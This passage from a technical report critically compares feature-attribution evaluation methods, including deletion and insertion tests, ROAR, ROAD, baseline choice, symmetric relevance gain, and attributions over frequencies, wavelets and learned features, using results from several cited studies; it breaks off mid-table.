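Deleting the top 3.125% of frequencies moves the estimate nearly eight times as far as deleting random frequencies. Both tests delete the same kind of feature, so this is good evidence that IG finds frequencies the network depends on.

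The comparison between the two IG rows is weaker because each method is tested in its own space. Kechris and colleagues model a clean pulse signal as two waves, one at the heart rate and one at twice that rate. Removing a few frequencies can therefore erase most of the signal, as with the pure tone in the previous section, while removing a few time points cannot. The table also has no row for random time points, so we cannot tell whether 10.1 is a poor result for that space.

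The changes are suspiciously large. Moving an estimate by 134 beats per minute takes a typical resting heart rate either below zero or above 190, so the network is probably responding erratically to an input outside its training distribution.

The other test uses a network that detects epileptic seizures from brain recordings, which ICA separates into 19 components. Removing the component with the highest IG score changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.178, compared with 0.008 for a random component. Keeping only the top component changed it by 0.070, compared with 0.440 for a random one. Because the test deletes only components, it supports IG's ranking of components but provides no evidence on whether components explain the network better than time points.

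### The Wavelet Attribution Method on sounds, images and volumes

Kasmi and colleagues compared WAM with four established methods on 400 clips of everyday sounds from ESC-50, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 298 three-dimensional medical images from AdrenalMNIST3D. They define faithfulness as insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. The table lists the two AUCs separately.

| Method | Sounds, ins. | Sounds, del. | Images, ins. | Images, del. | Volumes, ins. | Volumes, del. |
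|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.267 | 0.047 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.743 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.251 | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.680 | 0.731 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.274 | 0.201 | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.689 | 0.744 |
| Sensitivity | 0.220 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.751 | 0.742 |
| WAM, IG version | 0.436 | 0.260 | 0.419 | 0.049 | 0.719 | 0.621 |
| WAM, SmoothGrad version | 0.449 | 0.252 | 0.447 | 0.097 | 0.718 | 0.648 |

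(The paper's main table swaps the two WAM versions' insertion scores on images. The values above follow its appendix, which fits the faithfulness scores in both places.)

To interpret the table, we need to know what the test removed for each method. The appendix extends insertion and deletion from pixels to wavelet coefficients, which it describes as the features in this study. It does not specify whether the test also deleted wavelet coefficients for the four baselines (IG, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and sensitivity), so their deletion space is unclear on all three kinds of data.

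If the test removed pixels for the baselines, the study compares each method in its own space. A few coarse wavelet coefficients hold much of a photograph's energy, so adding them first quickly produces a blurred but recognisable picture, and a wavelet ranking could score well on insertion without identifying what the network uses. If the test removed wavelet coefficients for every method, the study compares all methods in one space, but WAM was designed for that space. In either case, ranking coefficients by size alone, without using the network, would be a useful control.

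IG's scores on images suggest that the test is unfair to some of the baseline methods. When insertion and deletion use the same replacement value, the insertion curve for any order is the deletion curve for the reverse order, read backwards. IG's insertion and deletion AUCs are both 0.113, so removing its highest-ranked features first worked no better than removing its lowest-ranked features first. Averaged across four network architectures, its AUCs are 0.150 for insertion and 0.149 for deletion. In the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, by contrast, deleting the pixels that IG ranked highest made the class score collapse. IG's chance-level performance here may come from the deletion space or from another detail of the test, such as how it orders negative scores. WAM's large lead over IG on images is therefore weak evidence for wavelets.

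On audio, WAM has the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores, but the paper describes WAM's deletion and faithfulness as equal to those of the other methods. IG has the highest faithfulness. The paper reports it as 0.264, although IG's insertion and deletion AUCs in the table differ by only 0.220. On SONYC-UST, a dataset of city sounds, both versions of WAM have a faithfulness of about −0.08, and IG has 0.15.

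Kasmi and colleagues also ran the SmoothGrad version of WAM on the mel-spectrogram, a time-frequency representation of sound with frequencies spaced roughly as people hear them. On ESC-50, wavelet coefficients looked far better on insertion, with an AUC of 0.449 compared with 0.169 for the mel-spectrogram. The mel-spectrogram looked better on deletion, where lower is better, with an AUC of 0.159 compared with 0.252. The preferred space therefore depends on the test, even with the same classifier and gradient method.

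Rankings on 3D volumes depend heavily on the network. With a transformer, the IG version of WAM has the best faithfulness on AdrenalMNIST3D. With a convolutional ResNet on the same scans, all four WAM variants rank below all six other methods, and SmoothGrad comes first.

Another measure, μ-fidelity, replaces sets of features with the baseline and correlates the drop in output with the sum of their scores, without ranking the features. WAM's advantage on images does not extend to this measure, on which its two versions average 0.213 and 0.171 across four architectures, compared with 0.228 for IG.

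### One attribution scored by position and by channel

With satellite images, researchers can change the deletion space while keeping the attributions fixed. Each image has several channels, one for each band of wavelengths, and a method can score one channel in one cell of a grid. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) introduces one such method, SSI, which computes Shapley values for the channels in each cell while leaving the rest of the image intact.

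These scores can be added up over channels to rank the cells, or over cells to rank the channels. Ma and colleagues use all three rankings:

- Joint deletion removes one channel in one cell at a time.
- Channel deletion removes a whole channel from the entire image at a time.
- Spatial insertion starts from an empty image and adds whole cells.

Each test removes or adds the same type of unit for every method, so all methods are compared in one space. Across tests, the units change but the attributions stay the same. This separates the effect of the units from the effect of the attributions, which the AudioMNIST experiment mixes. However, the spatial test is an insertion test, so a difference between the joint and spatial results could come from adding units instead of removing them, as well as from the change in units.

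The table shows the results when deleted values are replaced with their channel's mean. CUB-200 contains colour photographs of birds, EuroSAT 13-channel satellite images, and HLS Burn Scar six-channel satellite images of burnt land. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP approximate Shapley values. RISE produces only a spatial map, so Ma and colleagues multiply it by one score per channel.

| Method | CUB, joint del. | CUB, spatial ins. | EuroSAT, joint del. | EuroSAT, spatial ins. | HLS, joint del. | HLS, spatial ins. |
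|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.009 | 0.713 | 0.140 | 0.732 | 0.155 | 0.664 |
| IG | 0.011 | 0.290 | 0.210 | 0.662 | 0.216 | 0.629 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.011 | 0.285 | 0.208 | 0.661 | 0.215 | 0.632 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.018 | 0.348 | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.210 | 0.550 |
| RISE | 0.018 | 0.689 | 0.213 | 0.709 | 0.289 | 0.613 |

SSI comes first in every column, but the order of the other methods changes. On the bird photographs, RISE is last on joint deletion and a close second on spatial insertion. On the burn scars, KernelSHAP is second on joint deletion and last on spatial insertion.

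Joint deletion and channel deletion test in the same direction but delete different units. Ma and colleagues report both for four methods on the burn scars. SSI has 0.155 on joint deletion and 0.218 on channel deletion. The three gradient methods have 0.185 and 0.275 (Expected Gradients), 0.185 and 0.280 (Guided IG), and 0.278 and 0.581 (FullGrad). The order is the same on both tests, except that Expected Gradients and Guided IG tie on joint deletion, so changing the units does not always change the ranking.

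Joint deletion suits SSI particularly well. The test starts from the intact image, and SSI computes its scores with the rest of the image intact, using the same grid and replacement value. Ma and colleagues prove that a cell's SSI scores add up to its occlusion score, which is the drop in output when that cell is removed from the full image. IG and DeepSHAP instead score individual pixels, and their scores are then summed within each cell. This match cannot fully explain SSI's lead, because SSI also wins on spatial insertion, which starts from an empty image.

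Ma and colleagues also test whether a spatial map multiplied by one list of channel scores can replace the full grid of scores. They replace each method's scores with the closest product of that form and repeat the deletion test. SSI's AUC worsens from 0.140 to 0.168 on EuroSAT and from 0.155 to 0.166 on the burn scars. They conclude that the simpler form is insufficient, but the simplified SSI scores still beat the full scores of every other method in the table on all three datasets. Most of SSI's advantage therefore comes from how it computes the scores rather than from giving each cell its own channel profile.

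The same check gives a rough idea of the benchmark's noise. RISE's scores are already a spatial map multiplied by a list of channel scores, so the replacement should leave them unchanged. Its AUC stays at 0.018 on the bird photographs but moves from 0.213 to 0.197 on EuroSAT. That shift of 0.016 is larger than the differences between IG, DeepSHAP and RISE on joint deletion there, so their relative order is uncertain. SSI's lead of 0.068 is much larger than the shift.

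On the burn scars, Ma and colleagues also repeated joint deletion in the same feature space, replacing the channel mean with ROAD's noisy interpolation. Of the eight methods with both scores, RISE was last with the channel mean, at 0.289, and second with ROAD, at 0.129. KernelSHAP dropped from fourth to seventh. Several methods are within about 0.006 of RISE under ROAD, so its second place is not secure, but its move up from last place is much larger than that margin. The attributions and the units removed were the same in both tests, so how removed features are filled in can reorder methods as much as a change of deletion space.

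## What removed features are replaced with, in each space

A network built for 8,000 audio samples always receives 8,000 numbers, so a benchmark must replace each removed feature with another value. If b is the baseline and S is the set of removed features, the network receives bᵢ for every feature in S and the original value xᵢ for the rest. In frequency or wavelet coordinates, the test replaces coefficients in the same way and then applies the inverse transform. A deletion score therefore depends on both the ranking and the baseline. When Ma and colleagues changed only the baseline, RISE moved from last place to second on the burn scars.

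### What each replacement does to the input

Image benchmarks mostly use one of four kinds of replacement:

- A constant colour gives the removed region a sharp outline that the photograph did not have. Zero means black in raw pixel values, but many networks subtract the dataset's average colour first, and zero then means that average colour.
- A blur removes fine detail but leaves the colours and rough shapes, so the network may still recognise the object.
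- Random noise hides the content but adds a grainy texture that photographs rarely contain.
- Inpainting fills the region from its surroundings. The result looks natural, but it may restore what the test was trying to remove.

Zeroing frequencies creates different artifacts. Take a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1. Keeping only its lowest frequency gives a smooth wave that peaks at 4/π ≈ 1.27, outside the original range. Keeping more frequencies sharpens the jumps, but the wave still overshoots beside each jump by about 9% of the jump's size. In an image, this effect, called ringing, appears as faint ripples along edges.

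A click in an otherwise silent recording of 100 samples is a harder case. Zeroing any half of its Fourier coefficients halves the click's height and spreads a quarter of the original energy over the 99 silent samples, so removing frequency features adds sound in the time domain. Zeroing wavelet coefficients has more local effects. In an image, zeroing fine coefficients blurs edges and texture, while zeroing coarse ones keeps the edges but loses the shading between them.

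### How an unfamiliar input can pass for importance

Consider a network with four inputs:

f(x) = 4x₁ − 3(|x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄|)

Suppose x₂, x₃ and x₄ are neighbouring pixels with identical values in all the training data. The bracket is then zero on every real input, so the output is 4x₁, which equals 4 at (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Removed | Replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Zero | 0 |
| x₃ | Zero | −2 |
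| x₃ | Average of its neighbours | 4 |
| x₂, x₃ and x₄ | Zero | 4 |

In a deletion test with zeros, x₃ appears more important than x₁. The test measures how the function actually responds to x₃, but that response never occurs on real data, so it does not explain how the network computed 4. Removing all three neighbours together creates no edge between them, so it has no effect.

In real image networks too, isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the fall in output, concludes *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which compares attribution methods with random masking. Natural-looking replacements do not rule out the problem either. Samek and colleagues filled the gaps by inpainting in the test described earlier, where deleting IG's top pixels in effect created an adversarial example.

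### Rankings under eleven baselines

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how far the baseline alone can change a ranking. They ran over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the deletion test with baselines from four groups:

- noise, either uniform or Gaussian
- a single value, such as zero or the dataset's mean or median
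- local replacements, such as the image's own average colour or shuffled nearby pixels
- spectral replacements, which scramble the magnitudes or the phases of the image's Fourier coefficients

The deletion ranking changed substantially with the baseline, and results were similarly unstable for a vision transformer. The study replaces only pixels, even with the spectral baselines, so it does not show whether rankings over frequencies are equally unstable.

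A linear model f(x) = w·x + c shows why the ranking depends on the baseline. Replacing feature i with bᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

and the best order of removal follows this product. For f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 1), the falls are 2 and 3 with a zero baseline, so the test should remove x₂ first. With a baseline of 0.75 for both features, they are 1.25 and 0.75, and x₁ should go first. IG gives exactly these falls if it uses the same baseline as the test, so on a linear model a benchmark favours methods that share its baseline.

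Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG, RISE and occlusion all give the best order when the baseline is zero. They also state that sensitivity and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. The proof of this second claim appears to have a sign error. The noise averages ½, so it changes the output by +wᵢ/2 on average, and removing the features with the largest weights first raises the output fastest. Sensitivity would be optimal if the test subtracted the noise instead. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the example above reverses the best order without any noise.

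Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet, but Picard and colleagues do not consider them more reliable. They measured the distance, inside the network, from each altered image to the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from steps where it was closer. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly bring the image closer to the training data, whatever the baseline.

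They then compared how much information each baseline removed, measured by the fall in the network's logits (its outputs before they become probabilities), with how unfamiliar it made the image. The existing baselines that removed more information also made the image less familiar. Most were not neutral, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made up entirely of the baseline.

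Their remedy is to compute a blank image for each model:

1. Fix the magnitudes r of the image's Fourier coefficients at the dataset's average.
2. Adjust the phases φ to minimise ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(re^{iφ}))‖², where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and f_ℓ gives the activations just before the network's last layer.
3. Use the resulting image as the baseline.

If those activations reach zero, only the last layer's bias determines the output. This baseline had a better trade-off than the others, partly because the search minimises the activations from which both measures are computed. The model's response to the blank image also does not show how it responds to mixtures, since pasting pieces of that image into a photograph can still create edges. Picard and colleagues do not have a known correct ranking to check against.

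To extend the method to other spaces, a benchmark could transform the blank signal and use its coefficients as replacements, or search for a blank activation at a hidden layer. It would still need to check each partly deleted input, because only the fully deleted one is designed to be blank.

Picard and colleagues reject inpainting because it depends on the image. In their example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. When the snow is deleted, the inpainting model paints more snow, so the classifier still predicts a husky even though the attribution was right. This is a serious problem if the test is meant to remove the snow, but a small effect is correct if the test is meant to measure what a region adds beyond its surroundings.

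### Whether zeroing a frequency is a true deletion

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, argue that frequencies avoid the baseline problem. A pixel set to zero still has a value, so the input still has n entries, but setting one amplitude to zero in a signal made of n Fourier waves leaves a sum of n − 1 waves. They conclude that only removing a frequency is a true deletion, and that a deletion test over frequencies introduces no artefacts.

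The contrast comes from how they write the two cases. Any orthonormal basis e₁, …, eₙ gives

x = Σₖ zₖeₖ and ‖x‖² = Σₖ zₖ²

Setting the coefficient zⱼ to zero removes one term from the sum, lowers the energy by zⱼ² and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. This holds for waves, wavelets and pixels; for pixels, the basis element eₖ is an image with a single lit pixel. The zeroed coefficient stays in the list, which still has n entries.

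Zero has two advantages as a replacement value in frequency coordinates. First, subtracting the same average from every pixel changes only the frequency-zero coefficient, so setting any other coefficient to zero has the same effect before and after that normalisation. Second, if a signal's statistics do not change over time, its Fourier coefficients are roughly uncorrelated and, apart from frequency zero, average zero. Zero is then close to the best linear guess for a missing coefficient given the others, whereas the best guess for a missing pixel is usually close to the values of its neighbours. This second advantage is weaker for photographs, where edges align the phases of many frequencies.

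Neither advantage shows that a network treats the altered signal as normal. The claim also requires models to tolerate missing frequencies better than missing pixels, which has to be tested. Ringing is one reason to doubt that they do, and another is that deleting frequencies moved heart-rate estimates by 134 beats per minute.

Liu and colleagues' experiments do not settle what should replace removed frequencies. Their attribution method, Fast Fourier Correlation (FFC), changes the input by gradient descent to lower the network's loss, then scores each frequency by comparing the original input with the changed one. On ImageNet, deleting the 10% of frequencies that FFC ranked highest brought the network's confidence close to zero, while deleting the lowest-ranked 90% left it almost unchanged. For a vision transformer, 4% of the frequencies were enough to preserve 80% of the predictions.

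The study compares this with pixel methods by removing equal numbers of frequencies and pixels. The counting effect therefore applies, because photographs concentrate most of their energy in a few low frequencies. The study includes the control needed to check this, which ranks frequencies by coefficient size without using the network. The scores below, on CIFAR-10's small images, measure the gap between deleting the most important features first and deleting the least important first, and higher is better.

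| Ranking | Features removed | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFC | Frequencies | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Coefficient size alone | Frequencies | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| FullGrad | Pixels | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| IG | Pixels | 2.62 | 1.95 |
| Fourier transform of the IG map | Frequencies | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Coefficient size alone achieves 96% and 93% of FFC's score, and more than twice the score of every pixel method. Most of FFC's lead over the pixel methods can therefore be obtained without any information about the model.

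The FFC formula may explain part of the similarity. If F is a coefficient of the original image and F + D the same coefficient after gradient descent, the score simplifies to

|F| + 2Re(F·D̄)/|F|

where D̄ is the complex conjugate of D. Liu and colleagues subtract |F| to reduce the effect of size, but a factor of 2 in the formula leaves one |F| behind. When the change D is small, FFC simply ranks frequencies by size.

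The last row of the table is not a fair test of IG in frequency coordinates. Liu and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the finished pixel scores, instead of transforming the slopes and the signal separately before multiplying them.

A more direct test of the claim would remove equal energy in pixel space and in frequency space, then compare how far each altered image is from the training data. Matching energy would at least keep a space from scoring better because it has fewer, stronger features, although energy is not the same as information.

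### Retraining on the altered data

ROAR replaces the pixels that an attribution method scores highest with a fixed value in both the training and test images, then retrains the network so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. It measures the new network's accuracy on the altered test images and repeats the process for several removal rates and for every method. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR in 2019, and Song, Cha and Seo (2026) describe the full procedure in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*.

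The new network was trained on images with pixels removed, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from lost information. But the new network can learn to rely on whichever informative pixels remain, so removing one that the original network used may not lower the new network's accuracy.

The gaps themselves also carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method finds the object, and the test blanks it out. A new network trained on the blanked images can still tell the classes apart by the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the method gets a poor score.

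They express this with mutual information I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right, which the test is supposed to measure, is the class information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask itself, and the third is the part of that information which the altered image does not already provide. When the fill value is easy to recognise, the network can infer the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the whole second term counts towards the result.

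A mask can leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

ROAR can be applied to frequencies by zeroing coefficients before the inverse transform and retraining the network on the results. The choice of coefficients can still leak information about the label, because the network can learn which frequencies are missing. At a hidden layer, retraining the whole network would change the features being tested. A benchmark could freeze the early layers and retrain only the later ones, but it would still be testing a new model.

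### Filling gaps from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, makes the gaps hard to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise to hide the averaging from the network. The original network is run on the result without retraining.

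ROAD was tested on CIFAR-10 with eight methods, all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals). The table gives rank correlations between pairs of tests that should ideally agree.

| Tests compared | Fixed value | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
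| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, the smoothed version of IG ranked worst of four IG variants if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best if the least relevant were removed first. With interpolation, it ranked best in both orders. The two tests therefore agree much better with interpolation, although tests can also agree because they share a bias. Skipping retraining also cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

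ROAD depends on neighbours that predict each other. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, and the same idea should work for time points in a smooth recording. It helps little with Fourier coefficients that are roughly uncorrelated, because averaging the neighbours gives a value near zero plus noise. Random values with the typical strength of each frequency, much like the noise CartoonX uses within each wavelet scale, would match the data more closely. Learned features usually have no spatial order, so a benchmark would have to predict a missing feature from others that correlate with it.

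### The advantage of blurry maps

Both ROAR and ROAD favour smooth attribution maps. Song and colleagues show this most clearly with two rankings that don't depend on the model. One removes random single pixels, and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives ROAR accuracy on photographs of birds, where a lower score is considered better.

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
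|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.659 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.438 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 0.053 |

This is probably because a network can reconstruct an isolated pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large removed region. ROAD's interpolation does that reconstruction itself, which may be why it does not remove the bias.

Song and colleagues then smoothed real attribution maps with one of two simple filters, which used neither the image nor the model. They made 81 comparisons for each filter, covering three datasets, nine maps and three removal rates. The first filter improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76, and the second improved them in 76 and 78. Across unsmoothed maps, a measure of roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

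Such a filter cannot add information about the model, by the data processing inequality. Song and colleagues also construct a case where a map with no information about the model gets a better ROAR score than a faithful one. Suppose the label equals x₁, the input x₂ is irrelevant, and the model is equally likely to rely on either input. A faithful map marks whichever input the model uses, so half the time it leaves x₁ in place. A map that always marks x₁ scores better, although it is the same for every model.

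Some gains from smoothing may still be real. Averaging noisy measurements can make a ranking more accurate without adding information, and smoothing a noisy gradient map might do the same. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they are random, so their gains can't come from improved accuracy.

The bias affects comparisons between Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse, and IG, whose maps are grainy. It also affects comparisons across spaces. When wavelet scores are converted to pixels, those for coarse wavelets become broad patches and those for fine wavelets become scattered points, so the coarse explanation may score better on a pixel test because of its shape. A fairer comparison would remove patches of the same size for every method and include random masks as smooth as each map. Whole frequency bands may similarly score better than scattered frequencies if neighbouring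 frequencies carry overlapping information, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

### Training the model on deletions first

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, also train the model on altered images, but choose the deletions at random. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches.
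2. Fine-tune the network for 30 epochs, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of the training images.
3. For each test image, delete one patch at a time and record the fall in the class logit.
4. Add up the attribution scores within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the falls, and average it over the test images.

The position of the gap doesn't depend on the class, so it cannot reveal the class, and one fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every method. Fine-tuning barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images (76.1% before, 76.9% after). When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each image, accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% after.

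The ranking of methods was also stable. Replacing the zeros with random values or a blur, in both training and testing, gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. The same test without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so unfamiliar inputs affected the order, but not drastically.

Among the methods that work on any network, IG with a uniform baseline scored best. It beat IG with a zero baseline even though the test replaced removed features with zeros. Using the same baseline as the test guarantees the best feature order only on a linear model. None of the methods that work on any network scored above about 0.25 on the standard ResNet-50. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image, scored 0.797 with its own built-in explanations.

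The correct answer in this test is effectively an occlusion map, so occlusion with the same patches and replacement would score exactly 1. On the small model from the start of this report, occlusion gives (4, 5, 5, 1) and IG gives (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1). IG would therefore score 0.33, even though it beats occlusion on both the deletion and insertion tests. BagNet's high score is consistent with this, because BagNet sums local evidence and deleting a patch mostly removes that patch's own contribution. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores combinations of patches.

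This approach transfers well to frequencies. A benchmark could divide the spectrum into bands, fine-tune the network with one random band missing and correlate the scores in the same way. Comparing time with frequency would require training one network on both kinds of gap, since otherwise each space would have its own model. For features in a hidden layer, the layers after it could be fine-tuned on activations with a random feature missing, but the attributions would then explain the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

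### Combining the two orders of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, separate the order in which a test removes features from the way it fills the gaps. They combine both removal orders in one measure, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). Removing the least influential features first is insertion in reverse, so

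SRG = insertion AUC − deletion AUC

Removing features in a random order gives an expected SRG of zero whatever replaces them, because the reverse of a random order is also random. On the small model from the start of this report, IG has an SRG of 0.225, occlusion 0.075 and the gradient −0.225. Kasmi and colleagues' faithfulness score is the same quantity as SRG, and Liu and colleagues' score is closely related.

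Blücher and colleagues intended SRG to rank attribution methods consistently, whatever replaces the removed features. Picard and colleagues tested it on 12 methods with 10 replacements, or baselines, and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. They suggest that the earlier ranking looked stable because the tests did not include baselines that remove a lot of information.

A linear model supports Picard and colleagues on this point. For f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 1), with outputs divided by 5, removing x₂ first gives an SRG of +0.10 with a zero baseline and −0.05 with a baseline of 0.75. Removing x₁ first reverses the signs. SRG cancels the part of the score that every ranking shares, but not the baseline's effect on how much each feature contributes.

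SRG works in any space, including over learned features, because it needs only a ranking and a replacement. It does not remove the counting effect. In the earlier example, where the model outputs the signal's energy and the ranking is perfect, a pure tone has an SRG of about 0.98 over frequencies and 0.40 over time points. A single spike has an SRG of about 0.02 over frequencies and 0.99 over time points.

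## Comparing attributions at hidden layers and over learned features

Grad-CAM and IG usually explain different parts of a network. Grad-CAM scores positions in the last convolutional layer, so it covers only the final classification steps. IG normally scores pixels, so it covers every layer. A benchmark that compares the two maps is therefore comparing two feature spaces, even though both look like heatmaps of the same picture.

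### The same methods at the same layer

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) compares all methods at the same depths, using a scheme called ML-Att. The scheme treats the layers up to a chosen point as fixed preprocessing, and each method attributes the output to the activations at that point. Moving the point gives attributions at any depth.

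Their test measures localisation without removing anything. It places four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, each classified by the network with at least 99% confidence. The score for a photograph's class is the share of positive attribution that falls in that photograph's cell. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1. Maps from deeper layers are coarse, so Rao and colleagues enlarge them to the size of the grid. They computed 2,000 attributions per method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-152, and repeated the test on five other convolutional networks.

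IG and gradient times input barely favoured the correct cell at the input, but localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer. Grad-CAM localised very poorly at early layers. Most of the gap between Grad-CAM and IG at their usual depths therefore comes from the difference in depth.

Some gaps remained, since RISE scored poorly at every layer and LRP scored well at every layer, including the input. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, an earlier version of the study, claims in its introduction that differences between some methods disappear, but concludes that the gap "narrows considerably". The conclusion describes the methods as a whole more accurately.

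Part of the agreement at the last layer follows from algebra. In all of the networks except the two VGGs, global average pooling comes directly after this layer. If a linear classifier follows, the class score is

y = b + (1/N) Σₚ Σₖ wₖAᵏₚ

where Aᵏₚ is the activation of channel k at position p, wₖ is its weight and N is the number of positions. Gradient times input, summed over channels, gives position p a score of Σₖ wₖAᵏₚ/N. IG from zero gives the same score, and so does Grad-CAM before it discards negative values. The localisation score ignores negative values anyway, so the three methods should tie. The plain gradient is the same at every position, which leaves it at chance. The VGG networks have further nonlinear layers after the last convolution, so the agreement there is a more informative result.

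Comparing methods at the same layer is fairer but changes what they explain. An activation in the last layer can depend on a large part of the image, but enlarging the attribution map to the size of the image assumes that each activation depends mainly on the pixels underneath it. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which attributions near the input cover more of the network but localise worse.

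LRP seems to avoid this trade-off, but its score depends on a parameter γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ at 0.01 or below, LRP localised poorly, particularly at the input. Rao and colleagues suggest that the successful versions preserve the signs of the last-layer attributions down to the pixels. LRP's high score at the input may therefore partly reflect its score at the last layer.

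Smoothing IG's pixel maps with a wide enough Gaussian filter closed much of the gap, and on VGG19 the smoothed maps localised better than Grad-CAM's last-layer maps. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual grids rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. Smoothing also improved ROAR and ROAD scores in the previous section, where some of the gain came from bias. Bias is less of a concern here, because a smooth map that ignores the model averages 0.25 if each cell is the target equally often. IG's noisy pixel maps probably did contain information about the correct cell, and local averaging made it visible.

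### Rewriting activations as learned features

Choosing a layer still leaves open which coordinates to use within it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several methods for finding "concepts" in a layer solve versions of one problem. If the rows of a matrix A are the activations for n images, the aim is to find matrices U and V such that

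A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in activation space, which serves as a learned feature. Each row of U lists how strongly the features are present in one image. The methods differ in the constraints they impose:

- K-means allows each image only one feature, so it replaces the activation with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be orthogonal. It has the lowest squared error for a given number of features.
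- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative values in U and V, so it builds each activation by adding parts together.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a trained network to compute U and keeps most of its entries at zero.

Fel and colleagues compared the first three on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. Instability measures how much the features change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

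| Featurizer | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients at zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

They prefer NMF as a compromise, partly because earlier studies with human participants found its features easy to interpret.

Their concept deletion test adapts the usual deletion test to these features. Let u be the coefficients for one image and h the part of the network after the chosen layer. The test sets coefficients to zero, starting with the most important. After each step, it rebuilds the activation as uVᵀ and runs h on it. Concept insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores them in the same order. Neither test changes the image or reruns the earlier layers.

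### Comparing estimators and comparing feature sets

A benchmark over learned features involves two choices, the featurizer and the importance estimator. If the featurizer stays fixed, a difference in AUC comes from the rankings, as in a comparison of pixel methods on one image classifier.

If the estimator stays fixed and the featurizer changes, the test compares feature sets, and the counting effect returns. K-means gives each image a single non-zero coefficient. The table implies about 20 features per class, so if removing that coefficient reduces the output to zero, the deletion AUC is about 0.025. A featurizer that splits the same output equally among 20 features has an AUC of 0.5. K-means would score much better despite having the largest reconstruction error in the table.

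If we change both at once, we can't isolate the effect of either. The earlier reversal example shows why, if we treat its two pixels as hidden-layer neurons and its rotated coordinates as learned features. The deletion AUCs were as follows.

| Feature set | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
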